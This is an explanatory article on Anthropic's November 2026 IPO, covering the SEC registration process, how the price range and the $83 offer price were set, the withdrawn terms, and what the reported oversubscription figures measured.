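# Anthropic's November 2026 IPO: How It Was Priced, Enlarged and Traded on Its First Day

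## How a company sells its shares to the public, and where Anthropic stood

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of its shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, held its IPO in November 2026. The shares sold for $83 each, above the advertised range of $70 to $78, and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The base offering of 980 million shares raised roughly $81 billion, enough to make it the largest IPO on record, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The banks running the sale also used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion before fees, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the IPO closed.

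### From registration to closing

Before a US company offers or sells shares, it must register the transaction with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, or qualify for an exemption. To register, it files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of the S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its risks and the terms of the sale. SEC staff check the filing for disclosure that is missing, unclear or in conflict with the rules, and the company revises it in response. The staff do not assess whether the shares are a good investment, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a staff guide for individual investors.

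A company can submit its first draft confidentially, which keeps the early rounds of review out of public view. Anthropic (2026) did this in June and said only that the draft gave it the option to go public later. When a company publishes its S-1, the price is usually still missing. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves the number of shares and the price blank. A later amendment adds the number of shares and a provisional price range. This version is the preliminary prospectus, and its cover is marked "subject to completion".

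Once the company publishes a price range, it and its underwriters hold a roadshow, a series of meetings with potential investors, most of them institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds. The underwriters are the banks that market the shares, buy them from the sellers and resell them to investors. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Prohibited Conduct in Connection with IPO Allocations* (2005) explains that investors use the roadshow to learn about the company and its managers, while the banks use it to learn how many shares each investor would take and at what price.

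The banks record the answers in the order book, which lists how many shares each investor wants and at what price. The law prohibits sales until the SEC declares the registration statement effective, and Anthropic (2026) repeated in its roadshow announcement that it could not accept offers to buy before then. An entry in the order book is an indication of interest and does not commit the investor to buy.

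The banks also ask what an investor thinks the company is worth, where the shares might trade in three to six months, and whether the investor plans to hold them or sell immediately. They are not allowed to ask investors to place orders when trading opens, or to give more shares to those who promise to. The SEC regards such promises as manipulation because they create an appearance of scarcity and push up the early trading price. It issued the 2005 guidance after bringing enforcement cases against J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which all worked on Anthropic's IPO. Under the rule, banks have to choose a price without lining up buyers for the first day of trading.

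At the end of the roadshow, the SEC declares the registration effective, and the company and its lead banks set the final number of shares and the offer price, which is what investors pay in the IPO itself. Anthropic (2026) announced its price on 18 November, the day its registration took effect. The underwriters then decide which investors receive shares and how many. Most shares go to institutions and wealthy clients. Small investors could apply through some brokers, but Anthropic's IPO website did not guarantee that anyone would receive all or any of the shares they requested, according to Financer's consumer guide *Anthropic IPO*.

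Trading then starts on the exchange, where buyers and sellers set the share price. The company has no direct part in these trades. If a share it sold for $83 is resold for $100, the extra $17 goes to the investor who resold it. The last step is the closing, when the underwriters pay the sellers in the IPO and take delivery of the shares. Anthropic's closing came one day after trading began.

### Who sets the price, and what each side wants

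The underwriters use the order book to recommend a price, but formally the company "ultimately determines" it, as the SEC staff put it in their guide. In practice the two sides negotiate, and elsewhere in the guide the staff describe the price as a joint decision. Investors don't take part in the negotiation, but their orders are the main evidence used in it.

The company wants a high price because it raises more money. When the roadshow began, Anthropic planned to issue and sell about 801 million new shares, so each extra dollar on the offer price would have brought it about $801 million before fees. The selling stockholders, existing owners who offered about 24 million of their own shares in the IPO and would keep the proceeds, had the same reason to want a high price.

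The banks have mixed motives. Anthropic named 22 banks, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. They typically earn a percentage of the offer price, which gives them some reason to raise it. But they also have to sell every share, and the buyers are their own clients. With a hypothetical 2% fee, raising the price by one dollar would earn the banks two cents a share and cost their clients a dollar. The banks' interest in a higher price is therefore comparatively weak, although a bank that plainly underprices an IPO risks annoying the company that hired it.

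Investors who expect an allotment want a low offer price. If the shares then rise on the first day, these investors have an immediate gain, at least on paper. The company may conclude from the same rise that it could have charged more.

Individuals mostly buy new stocks on the exchange, where they pay the market price rather than the offer price. Founders, employees and early investors have generally agreed not to sell their shares for a set period, typically 180 days, and banks discourage their clients from reselling immediately. With so few shares available, strong demand can drive the price up steeply. The underwriters can also buy shares in the first days to keep the price from falling far below the offer price. An early trading price is therefore an imperfect guide to what the shares will sell for later, when more of them can be sold.

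### Anthropic before the IPO

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and five others founded Anthropic in 2021. He is its chief executive and she is its president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity.

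Buyers in the IPO got little control over the company. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the voting rights. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the total vote on general stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.

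Private investors had been raising their valuation of Anthropic very quickly. It was $183 billion in December 2025 (Fortune, 2026). On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H funding round at a valuation of $965 billion, the last private valuation before the IPO. That figure is "post-money", meaning that it includes the $65 billion just invested, so the investors valued the existing business at $900 billion. The round put Anthropic's valuation above that of its rival OpenAI for the first time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

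Revenue had grown even faster than the valuation. The S-1 shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). An amended filing on 2 November added the third quarter, when growth slowed, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17 billion, after rising about 144% the quarter before.

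The filing contains two very different figures for Anthropic's losses. The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed its revenue. The net loss also includes financing costs, taxes and changes in the value of certain debts. The nine-month totals for revenue and net loss below are from ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), an Associated Press story. The nine-month operating loss is the sum of the two periods, and the third-quarter charge is the difference between the other two entries in its row.

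| 2026, in billions of dollars | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104 |
| Accounting charge within the net loss | 72.4 | about 22 | 94 |

The accounting charge comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a note converts into ten shares worth $10 each, the right to convert is worth $100. If the shares rise to $50, that right is worth $500, and a company that carries the note at its current value has to record the extra $400 as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company. Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss therefore resulted from the rise in its own valuation.

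Press accounts have muddled the causes of Anthropic's net loss. Stan attributes much of it to a "one-off charge", but the charge appeared in the first half and again in the third quarter. ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026) treats the first-half net loss as a sign of how much Anthropic was spending, although nine-tenths of that loss came from the revaluation of the notes. Stan also gives first-half revenue as $16.2 billion, while the other reports of the filing give $16.3 billion. Even without the charge, the nine-month net loss is about $10 billion, well above the operating loss, and neither ABC News nor Nolan itemises the difference.

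Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on the high price of computing capacity bought on short contracts, and also cited $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's preferred "adjusted" measure excludes both those charges and employees' stock-based pay. Its adjusted margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Stock-based pay is a real cost to the other stockholders, so the adjusted figure somewhat overstates profitability. Before the third-quarter accounts came out, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) said flatly in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the business was profitable, because operations had brought in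 $3.9 billion of cash in the first half. That is a fair reading of the cash flow.

Anthropic still had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It had committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion of that due within twelve months. Its funds could cover the first year's commitments twice over, but less than a fifth of the total.

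### The timeline

The draft S-1 spent nearly five months in confidential review, but investors had only 23 days between the first public S-1, which ran to more than 300 pages, and the day the price was set. The roadshow took up the last eight of those days.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 28 May | Anthropic announced the funding round that valued it at $965 billion |
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC |
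| 26 October | Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly, with no price or number of shares |
| 2 November | Anthropic amended the S-1 to add third-quarter results |
| 10 November | Anthropic began the roadshow and published the $70 to $78 price range |
| 17 November | Anthropic filed a further amendment with the same price range |
| 18 November | The SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic set the offer price at $83 |
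| 19 November | The shares began trading on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT |
| 20 November | Anthropic closed the IPO |

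## How the $70 to $78 range was set

The price range Anthropic published on 10 November valued the company at roughly $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, including shares that stock options and unvested awards could create. In August, some of its backers had expected a valuation of $2 trillion. Over the next three months, Anthropic's growth slowed, AI stocks fell and large investors pressed for a lower price.

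### How banks work out a range

Banks estimate what the company is worth and divide by the number of shares. They usually start with comparable companies whose shares already trade, and divide each one's market value by its revenue or profit to get a multiple. They then apply a similar multiple to the new company's revenue or profit, adjusting for differences in growth and risk. Anthropic had made an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026, so its revenue was the more usable figure.

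For a company that grows this fast, last year's revenue is badly out of date, and investors look at the run rate instead. This is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, commonly the latest month multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, up from roughly $71 billion in late September, according to the filing of 10 November as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. At the top of the price range, the multiple was therefore:

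$1.4 trillion ÷ $81 billion ≈ 17

At the bottom of the range, the multiple was just under 16. It changes considerably with the inputs. Multiplying third-quarter revenue of $17 billion by four gives $68 billion a year and a multiple of almost 21. Leaving out options and awards lowers the valuation to about $1.02 trillion and the multiple to less than 13. Multiples are useful for comparing two companies only if both are calculated with the same measures of revenue and valuation.

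Commentators had this problem in August, when the valuation under discussion was $2 trillion. The Next Web calculated that this was 43 times sales, using the revenue Anthropic had last disclosed. Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO* that he calculated roughly 30 times, using a newer run rate of $65 billion. By his measure, the multiple nearly halved between August and November, because the valuation fell by 30% while the run rate rose by about a quarter.

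Banks also usually price an IPO at a discount, because buyers are taking on a company with no trading record and could wait to buy the shares on the exchange. If similar listed companies traded at 20 times their run rate, the same multiple would value Anthropic at $1.62 trillion, and a 15% discount would lower that to about $1.38 trillion, close to the top of the actual range. The multiple and the discount are invented for this example, and Anthropic's banks have not published theirs. In the published range, each extra dollar per share added about $18 billion to the valuation.

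Anthropic had few close comparables. OpenAI was still private, and SpaceX, which went public in June at nearly $1.75 trillion, is also a rocket and satellite business. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, argued in October that investors would "price" Anthropic and OpenAI rather than value them, a point he repeats in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026). Pricing a company means looking at what investors currently pay for similar companies, using a measure such as the run rate, instead of estimating the cash it will produce over its lifetime. If he is right, a fall in other AI stocks would lower Anthropic's range even if nothing had changed at Anthropic.

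The last input is feedback from investors. US rules allow a company to sound out large institutions before the roadshow, a practice known as "testing the waters". Anthropic held such meetings in San Francisco before it made its prospectus public, according to a CNBC report summarised by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. Investors repeatedly asked the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, about competition, pressure on margins from open-source models, and what would happen if data-centre construction slowed, a concern that became much more pressing in November.

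### From $2 trillion to about $1 trillion

Anthropic did not announce a valuation before the roadshow. The earlier figures came from press reports, most of which cited unnamed people, and may not all be based on the same share count.

On 13 August, The Next Web relayed a Financial Times report that six of Anthropic's backers expected an IPO in October at a $2 trillion valuation. The backers already owned shares, so they had an incentive to promote a high valuation.

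In mid-October Anthropic gave investors third-quarter revenue figures that implied slower growth. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* reported that this would probably limit the valuation, and suggested that the company had waited too long to go public. On 15 October Mark (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s $2 trillion IPO pitch meets slower growth* that some investors were now talking about $1.5 trillion. As late as 23 October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Valuation Reports Range From $1.5 Trillion to $2 Trillion* (2026) cited both a Reuters report of about $1.5 trillion and a Bloomberg report of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion.

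The full third-quarter accounts came out on 2 November. The next day, Shao (2026) reported in *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side* that analysts thought a lot would have to go right for buyers to beat the market, even if the IPO valued Anthropic at less than $1.5 trillion.

AI stocks had been unsteady since at least the middle of October. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, fell 15.5% on 14 October because investors doubted it could borrow cheaply enough to keep growing, according to ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026), an Associated Press story. The much bigger fall followed the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats made large gains and voters in several states backed limits on data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq had its largest one-day drop in 19 months, according to The Straits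 Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), a Reuters story. The session erased nearly $2.5 trillion of market value, and Nolan puts the index's loss for the week at 5.5%.

The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that three major investors planning to take part in the IPO thought $1.5 trillion was too high. One of them suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout*, which relayed the story. An investor also proposed raising about $80 billion instead of $100 billion, and another mentioned a possible delay.

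Four people familiar with the discussions gave a similar account in Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (6 November 2026). They said some investors now saw $1.5 trillion as the high end, and some doubted that the roadshow could start the following week. They also thought Anthropic might have to offer a bigger discount, because investors knew how much money it needed for its computing commitments.

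By 10 November the range under discussion was $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 13 August | $2 trillion | Six backers, to the Financial Times |
| 15 October | $1.5 trillion | Some investors, according to Mark |
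| By 23 October | $1.5 trillion; $1.8 to $2 trillion | Investor discussions, in Reuters and Bloomberg respectively |
| 5 November | Closer to $1 trillion | One investor, to the Wall Street Journal |
| 6 November | $1.5 trillion as the high end | Four people, to Reuters |
| By 10 November | $1.1 to $1.3 trillion | Potential investors, in Bloomberg |
| 10 November | $1.26 to $1.4 trillion | The filed range, with options and awards |

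The push for a $1 trillion valuation came from prospective buyers, who have an incentive to ask for a low price. The most extreme figure also came from a single investor. Whether that investor got the requested price depends on which shares are counted. Reuters calculated that the top of the filed range valued the outstanding shares at $1.02 trillion, while the $1.4 trillion figure also includes options and awards.

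Anthropic did have good news on the day the range came out, an October revenue run rate of $81 billion. The company had left the October figure blank in its previous filing, and Reuters had reported that investors were waiting for it.

### The terms Anthropic withdrew

Late on Monday 9 November, an Anthropic representative emailed the banks a version of the filing with different terms. A second email followed within hours, saying the pricing figures were wrong and an updated filing would come later. Reuters saw the emails and published the terms. The next morning Anthropic announced a smaller sale with a slightly lower maximum price.

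| | Withdrawn version | Filed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares on offer | about 866.7 million | 825 million |
| Price range | $70 to $80 | $70 to $78 |
| Proceeds at the bottom of the range | about $60.7 billion | $57.75 billion |
| Proceeds at the top of the range | $69.3 billion | $64.35 billion |

The maximum offering size fell by about $5 billion, about $3.3 billion of it from offering fewer shares and $1.7 billion from cutting the top price by $2. The bottom of the range stayed at $70. These totals include money for selling stockholders, so Anthropic's own share of the filed maximum was about $62.5 billion before fees.

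Nobody has publicly established why the two versions differed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), Reuters could not determine what was wrong with the first version, and Anthropic declined to comment. The post also cites a report by The Information that Anthropic's outside lawyers had sent the wrong documents. That may well be how the figures reached the banks, but it is still unclear whether those figures came from an old draft, a plan Anthropic had dropped or a mistake.

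Explanations for the change are conjecture. Parekh attributed it to negotiation with the market, and also reported a Wall Street theory that Anthropic changed the first set of terms because they looked likely to beat SpaceX's record. SpaceX raised $75 billion before its underwriters bought extra shares, and neither version of Anthropic's base offering would have reached that amount. If Anthropic's underwriters bought 15% more shares at the top price, the filed version would raise about $74 billion and the withdrawn version nearly $80 billion. The withdrawn version would therefore have beaten the record only if the extra shares were counted for Anthropic but not for SpaceX. Anthropic also broke the record nine days after the first email, which makes it hard to believe that it was trying to avoid doing so.

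### Reasons to start low

A company can raise its range during the roadshow, or set a price above it, and investors will take this as a sign of strong demand. Cutting the range signals weak demand, and investors who had planned to buy may pull out. Banks therefore have a reason to start with a range at which they are confident of selling the shares. A modest range also brings in investors who would have ignored a higher one, and their orders can support a higher price.

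Dan Ives, a technology analyst at Yorkville Ives & Co., made this case in a note on the day the range came out. *Anthropic sets a $1.4 trillion IPO target* (Estrada, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a deal of this size gets one shot at its debut". He favoured a valuation of roughly $1 trillion, counting only shares outstanding, with room to move towards $1.2 trillion if there were enough orders. *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX* (Forlini, 2026) also cites experts who called the lower valuation a smart strategy.

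There is some evidence that Anthropic's banks were thinking along these lines. On 11 November, one day after the range came out, the Financial Times reported that they were already looking at a price above $78. Estrada reports that the bankers were considering a higher price, while Professional Adviser's *Anthropic bankers preparing to increase IPO valuation to $1.5trn* (2026) reports that they expected one. Both mention a valuation of $1.5 trillion or more. At $18 billion of valuation per dollar of share price, $1.5 trillion comes to a little over $83 a share, almost exactly the final price.

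This striking match doesn't prove that the banks had $83 in mind when they chose the range, because orders on the first day of the roadshow may have been better than they expected. Bankers also gain from reports of a higher price, since investors who fear missing out may ask for more shares. Three backers told the Financial Times that Anthropic wanted to raise as much cash as possible. A low final price would work against that aim, but a low starting range would not necessarily do so. Most likely, the banks chose a cautious range days after a market rout and expected to go higher if the market held up.

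### The market up to pricing

The market was unsettled during the roadshow, largely because of Nvidia, which supplies chips to Anthropic and had agreed to buy some of its stock. On 9 November Nvidia's shares closed down more than 4%. Its board had opened an independent investigation after reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been the target of a Chinese intelligence-gathering effort. Beijing called the accusations baseless, and Nvidia said that Huang supported the review.

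Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% at the open but closed down 4.3%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). AMD and Broadcom, two other chip companies, each gained more than 5% as investors looked for firms that might take business from Nvidia. The Nasdaq lost only 0.4%. Investors were moving money between AI stocks rather than abandoning them, which was better news for Anthropic than the headlines suggested. Some AI stocks still swung sharply, including CoreWeave, which rose 25% on 11 November after encouraging results and fell 7% the next day.

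Interest rates were a broader problem. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose to 5.1% on 12 November, and traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise in December at about 91%. Higher rates make profits far in the future worth less today, which hurts companies like Anthropic whose valuations depend on those profits. On Monday 16 November, Nvidia fell another 4%, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell for the third day in a row.

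Anthropic could have postponed its IPO. Firmus, an Australian data-centre company, had called off its own in October because of the market. But waiting was also risky, as ABC News pointed out the day before pricing. Nearly 400 companies went public in the US in 2021, but only 71 did in 2022, after investors began to fear a recession. Borrowing had become more expensive, and newly elected Democrats who had promised to restrain the industry would take office in January. Going ahead would also let Anthropic list before OpenAI.

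## What the reported orders measured

During Anthropic's roadshow, press reports put investors' orders at twice the shares on offer, then six times, then nearly seven. Bankers call this ratio oversubscription. On 18 November, hours before the company set its price, the reported orders totaled close to $500 billion. All of these figures came from unnamed people, and investors could cancel any of the orders.

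### How an order book works

In the simplest order, an investor asks for a quantity, in shares or dollars, and accepts whatever price the company and its banks settle on. In a limit order, the investor also sets the most they will pay. If a fund asks for a million shares at up to $80 and the offer price is $81, its order is not filled. Some investors ask for different quantities at different prices, such as two million shares at $75 but only one million at $80. The lead banks combine all the orders in one book to see how much demand is left at each price.

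Suppose a company offers 100 shares. Investors order 300 shares at any price, 150 at up to $82 and 250 at up to $78.

| Offer price | Shares still wanted | Oversubscription |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $78 | 700 | 7 times |
| $80 | 450 | 4.5 times |
| $83 | 300 | 3 times |

A banker could truthfully call this book seven times oversubscribed, even though more than half the orders would drop out at $83. The totals reported for Anthropic do not separate orders by price limit, so outsiders can't tell how many would have remained at a higher price.

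A fund can cut or withdraw its order at no charge until the registration takes effect, because no sale is lawful before then. After pricing, the banks tell each investor how many shares it will get and confirm the purchase. The investor owes no money until that confirmation. Backing out at the last minute is only fairly mildly deterred, since the fund may annoy the banks and get fewer shares in the next IPO.

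The banks don't have to divide the shares in proportion to the orders. They generally favour investors they expect to hold the stock for years, those who gave useful views on the price, and large "anchor" investors whose early orders encourage others. Bankers told prospective buyers that Anthropic would give priority to its existing backers and that some others would get less than they expected, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

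Investors who expect to receive only part of their order ask for more than they want. A fund that wants $100 million of stock and expects to receive a sixth of its order will ask for $600 million. If every investor in a $60 billion IPO inflates its order sixfold, and together they want $90 billion, the orders come to $540 billion. The banks can then report that the IPO is nine times oversubscribed when real demand is 1.5 times the supply.

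Press reports of heavy demand can lead investors to pad their orders further. A fund that read on 12 November that orders were six times the supply had a reason to increase its own order, which would have raised the next reported figure. The chance to resell shares was another reason to ask for too many. Bloomberg reported that some investors were offering others part of their expected allotment for a fee. The Next Web reported that the broker JonesTrading was marketing a block of up to $500 million at 3% to 5% above the offer price. Anthropic, however, said it did not recognise transfers it had not approved.

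Padding an order is risky because a fund that asks for six times what it wants could be allotted far too much if other investors withdraw. Funds therefore tend to pad most when they are confident that an IPO is popular, so a very high multiple is at least a sign that investors expect others to want the shares.

### From twice to nearly eight times

By the end of the roadshow's first day, orders were about twice the shares available, according to a Reuters report cited in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX's pace* (Dina, 2026). On 11 November, Bloomberg reported orders for several times the supply and said large, anchor-size orders were driving demand. The early jump therefore came largely from big investors, before most of the roadshow had happened.

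| Date in November 2026 | Reported orders | First reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 November | About twice the shares on offer | Reuters |
| 11 November | Several times | Bloomberg |
| 12 November | About six times | Bloomberg and Reuters |
| 15 November | Close to seven times | Bloomberg |
| 18 November | Nearly $500 billion | Press reports before pricing, according to Ehsan |

The first and third rows give the dates of the orders, and the other rows give dates of publication. Other outlets repeated the figures, which can make them look better confirmed than they are. For instance, Pereira's *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer* cites the same Bloomberg report as Dina. Even where Reuters and Bloomberg agree, their reporters may have spoken to the same people.

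Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, attributes about $400 billion of the last figure to institutions and close to $100 billion to individuals. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had planned to close the book on 17 November, so this total probably covers all or nearly all of the orders.

One of Bloomberg's sources said that demand was much hotter than it had been for SpaceX at the same stage, and that the only comparable deal was the 2020 IPO of Snowflake, a data-storage company. Snowflake's shares rose 112% on their first day, compared with 17% for Anthropic's, as Stan reported. Orders for seven times the $3.9 billion Snowflake raised would come to about $27 billion, while seven times Anthropic's original offering was about $450 billion. The same multiple therefore takes far fewer buyers to reach in a small IPO.

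### The same orders, divided differently

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at up to $78 each, or $64.35 billion of stock. It ended up selling 980 million at $83, for $81.34 billion. Dividing the reported orders by each amount gives:

$500 billion ÷ $64.35 billion ≈ 7.8

$500 billion ÷ $81.34 billion ≈ 6.1

Both multiples describe the same $500 billion in orders. Ehsan notes that this figure was originally compared with the smaller offering, although the article's headline compares it with the larger one. Other denominators are also defensible.

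| Shares counted | Price | Value | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 825 million, as first offered | $70 | $57.75 billion | 8.7 |
| 825 million, as first offered | $78 | $64.35 billion | 7.8 |
| 980 million, the base offering | $83 | $81.34 billion | 6.1 |
| 1,127 million, with the underwriters' option | $83 | $93.54 billion | 5.3 |

All four multiples are slightly too high because they were calculated from $500 billion, and the orders came to nearly that much. If the orders were $480 billion, the 7.8 would be 7.5 and the 6.1 would be 5.9.

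The dollar value of the orders also depends on the share price used. Seven times the original offering is 5.775 billion shares, worth about $450 billion at $78 a share and $479 billion at $83. A reporter could fairly describe the second amount as nearly $500 billion. The published reports don't show whether the figures of 15 and 18 November describe almost the same order book, valued at a higher price the second time, or whether investors placed a further $50 billion of orders in between.

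The multiple also depends on the price range, because a low range attracts more orders. The top of Anthropic's range valued the company at about $1.4 trillion, which was less than some investors had expected, according to Bloomberg. A company could get a very high multiple by offering few shares at a low price.

How much of the $500 billion was padding is unknown, and estimates of real demand depend heavily on it. Suppose institutions asked for three times what they wanted and individuals for twice. Real demand would have been about $183 billion, or 2.3 times the final offering. If institutions instead asked for five times what they wanted, with individuals still at twice, it would have been $130 billion, or 1.6 times. These padding rates are invented, but even the higher one leaves more than enough demand to sell every share.

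### Kedrosky's case against the figures

A few hours before Anthropic set its price, the investor and writer Paul Kedrosky dismissed the reported multiples in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth* (2026), calling oversubscription "almost meaningless" as a measure of real demand. The banks choose the size of the offering, help set the price, collect the orders, decide who gets shares and then leak the result. In his view, no IPO happens without more orders than shares, so investors learn very little from hearing that one is oversubscribed. He also points out that institutions routinely ask for more shares than they want, and says he once bid for the whole of Facebook's IPO.

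This is a good reason not to be impressed that an IPO is oversubscribed, but a weaker reason to dismiss comparisons between IPOs. If all funds pad their orders by roughly the same factor, an IPO with orders for seven times the supply still has more demand, relative to its size, than one with orders for twice the supply.

Kedrosky's main evidence is a 2008 paper that sorted 256 Hong Kong IPOs from 1993 to 1997 into groups by how heavily investors had subscribed to them and compared their returns. By his account, the most heavily subscribed group rose 60% on the first day on average, the middle group rose 14.9%, and the least subscribed group fell 6.7%. For investors who bought after trading began, later returns were lower in the more heavily subscribed groups.

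| Group of Hong Kong IPOs | First day | Next six months | Next twelve months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High demand | +60% | −20.3% | −11.3% |
| Low demand | −6.7% | +0.9% | +24.8% |

After a year, the low-demand group was 36.1 percentage points ahead. Kedrosky concludes that the hottest IPOs later performed worst, and says researchers have since found the same pattern in other countries.

These results don't fit well with his claim that oversubscription is almost meaningless. In Hong Kong, IPOs with high demand jumped on the first day, on average, while those with low demand fell. But high demand did not identify good stocks to buy on the exchange. If the later returns are measured from the end of the first day, $100 of shares allotted at the offer price in the high-demand group grew to $160 that day and was worth about $142 a year later. In the low-demand group, $100 fell to about $93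 and then recovered to about $116. Compounding group averages is only approximate, but investors with allotments in the high-demand IPOs seem to have done better, at least on the shares they managed to get.

Kedrosky's more recent example, the August 2026 IPO of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has the same pattern. Individuals ordered 5,526 times the shares available to them. A week after trading began, the shares had fallen 30% from their first-day close but were still worth nearly four times the offer price.

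Hong Kong's multiples also counted a different kind of order from Anthropic's. People who applied for shares in a Hong Kong public offering at that time had to send the money with the application, and many borrowed it and paid interest on the loan. Anthropic's investors placed orders for free. This difference partly supports Kedrosky's conclusion, since a count of orders is likely to be less informative when placing them costs nothing, but it also makes the Hong Kong study a poorer guide to what will happen to Anthropic's shares.

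Anthropic's 17% first-day gain is close to the average for the middle group in Hong Kong and far below the high-demand group's 60%. A single IPO can't confirm or refute an average, and a price that the company has already raised leaves less room for a first-day jump. SpaceX, a second recent case, opened at $150 in June, against an offer price of $135. By mid-November its shares were about 7% below that opening price and 3% above the offer price, Pereira reports. As in Hong Kong, people who bought at the open had lost money and those with allotments were slightly ahead, but technology stocks generally had also fallen since the summer.

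Kedrosky's last piece of evidence is that Americans were searching Google for "Anthropic IPO" about a third as often as they had searched for "SpaceX IPO" at the same stage. Yet individuals had ordered nearly as much stock, close to $100 billion compared with more than $100 billion for SpaceX. Padded orders could explain the mismatch, but so could a smaller number of wealthier buyers who each wanted more stock.

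### Why a higher price and a bigger sale are better evidence

Ehsan agrees that funds pad their orders and that the $500 billion is weak evidence of how much stock they would have bought at $83. The article gives more weight to Anthropic and its banks raising both the price and the number of shares that evening.

These decisions are better evidence than a leaked multiple because a bank loses nothing by leaking a high number, but it could have lost a lot by misjudging the orders. If little of the demand had been real, the 22 banks could have ended up owning billions of dollars of stock that nobody wanted at $83, and the clients who did buy would have blamed them for the losses. The banks also had information that outsiders lacked, including the price limits in the book and, from earlier IPOs, which funds habitually ask for too much.

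A company usually has to accept a lower price to sell more shares. Anthropic increased the number of shares by 19% and still priced them 6% above the top of the range, so buyers spent 26% more than the original maximum.

That increase is large, but small next to the reported orders. If investors had firmly wanted 7.8 times the original offering, Anthropic could have sold several times as much stock. The banks and the company evidently did not take the orders at face value, though they may have had other reasons for restraint. The final terms show that investors were willing to pay $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the total that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* also gives. That is about a sixth of the reported orders, and the pricing does not show whether the rest reflected firm demand.

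### Which institutions received shares

About 1,200 institutions placed orders and more than half received no shares, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Wallstreetcn. In SpaceX's IPO, about a third of the investors who placed orders received no shares.

The average institutional order for Anthropic was about $333 million. If individuals took a full 20% of the base offering, about $65 billion of stock was left for institutions. There were fewer than 600 of them, so the average allotment would have been more than $108 million. Actual allotments must have varied greatly, because so much of the demand came from anchor-size orders.

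Orders were six times the supply, but most funds received nothing and the rest received considerably more than a sixth of what they asked for. A fund that had padded its order to allow for a proportional cut could easily have ended up with more shares than it wanted, or fewer.

Bloomberg's sources said the banks strongly favoured US investors and many foreign orders went unfilled. Christophe Pouchoy, a fund manager at La Financière de l'Echiquier in France, said the great majority of European investors got no shares, and that Europeans find it hard to get shares in US IPOs even when demand is lower.

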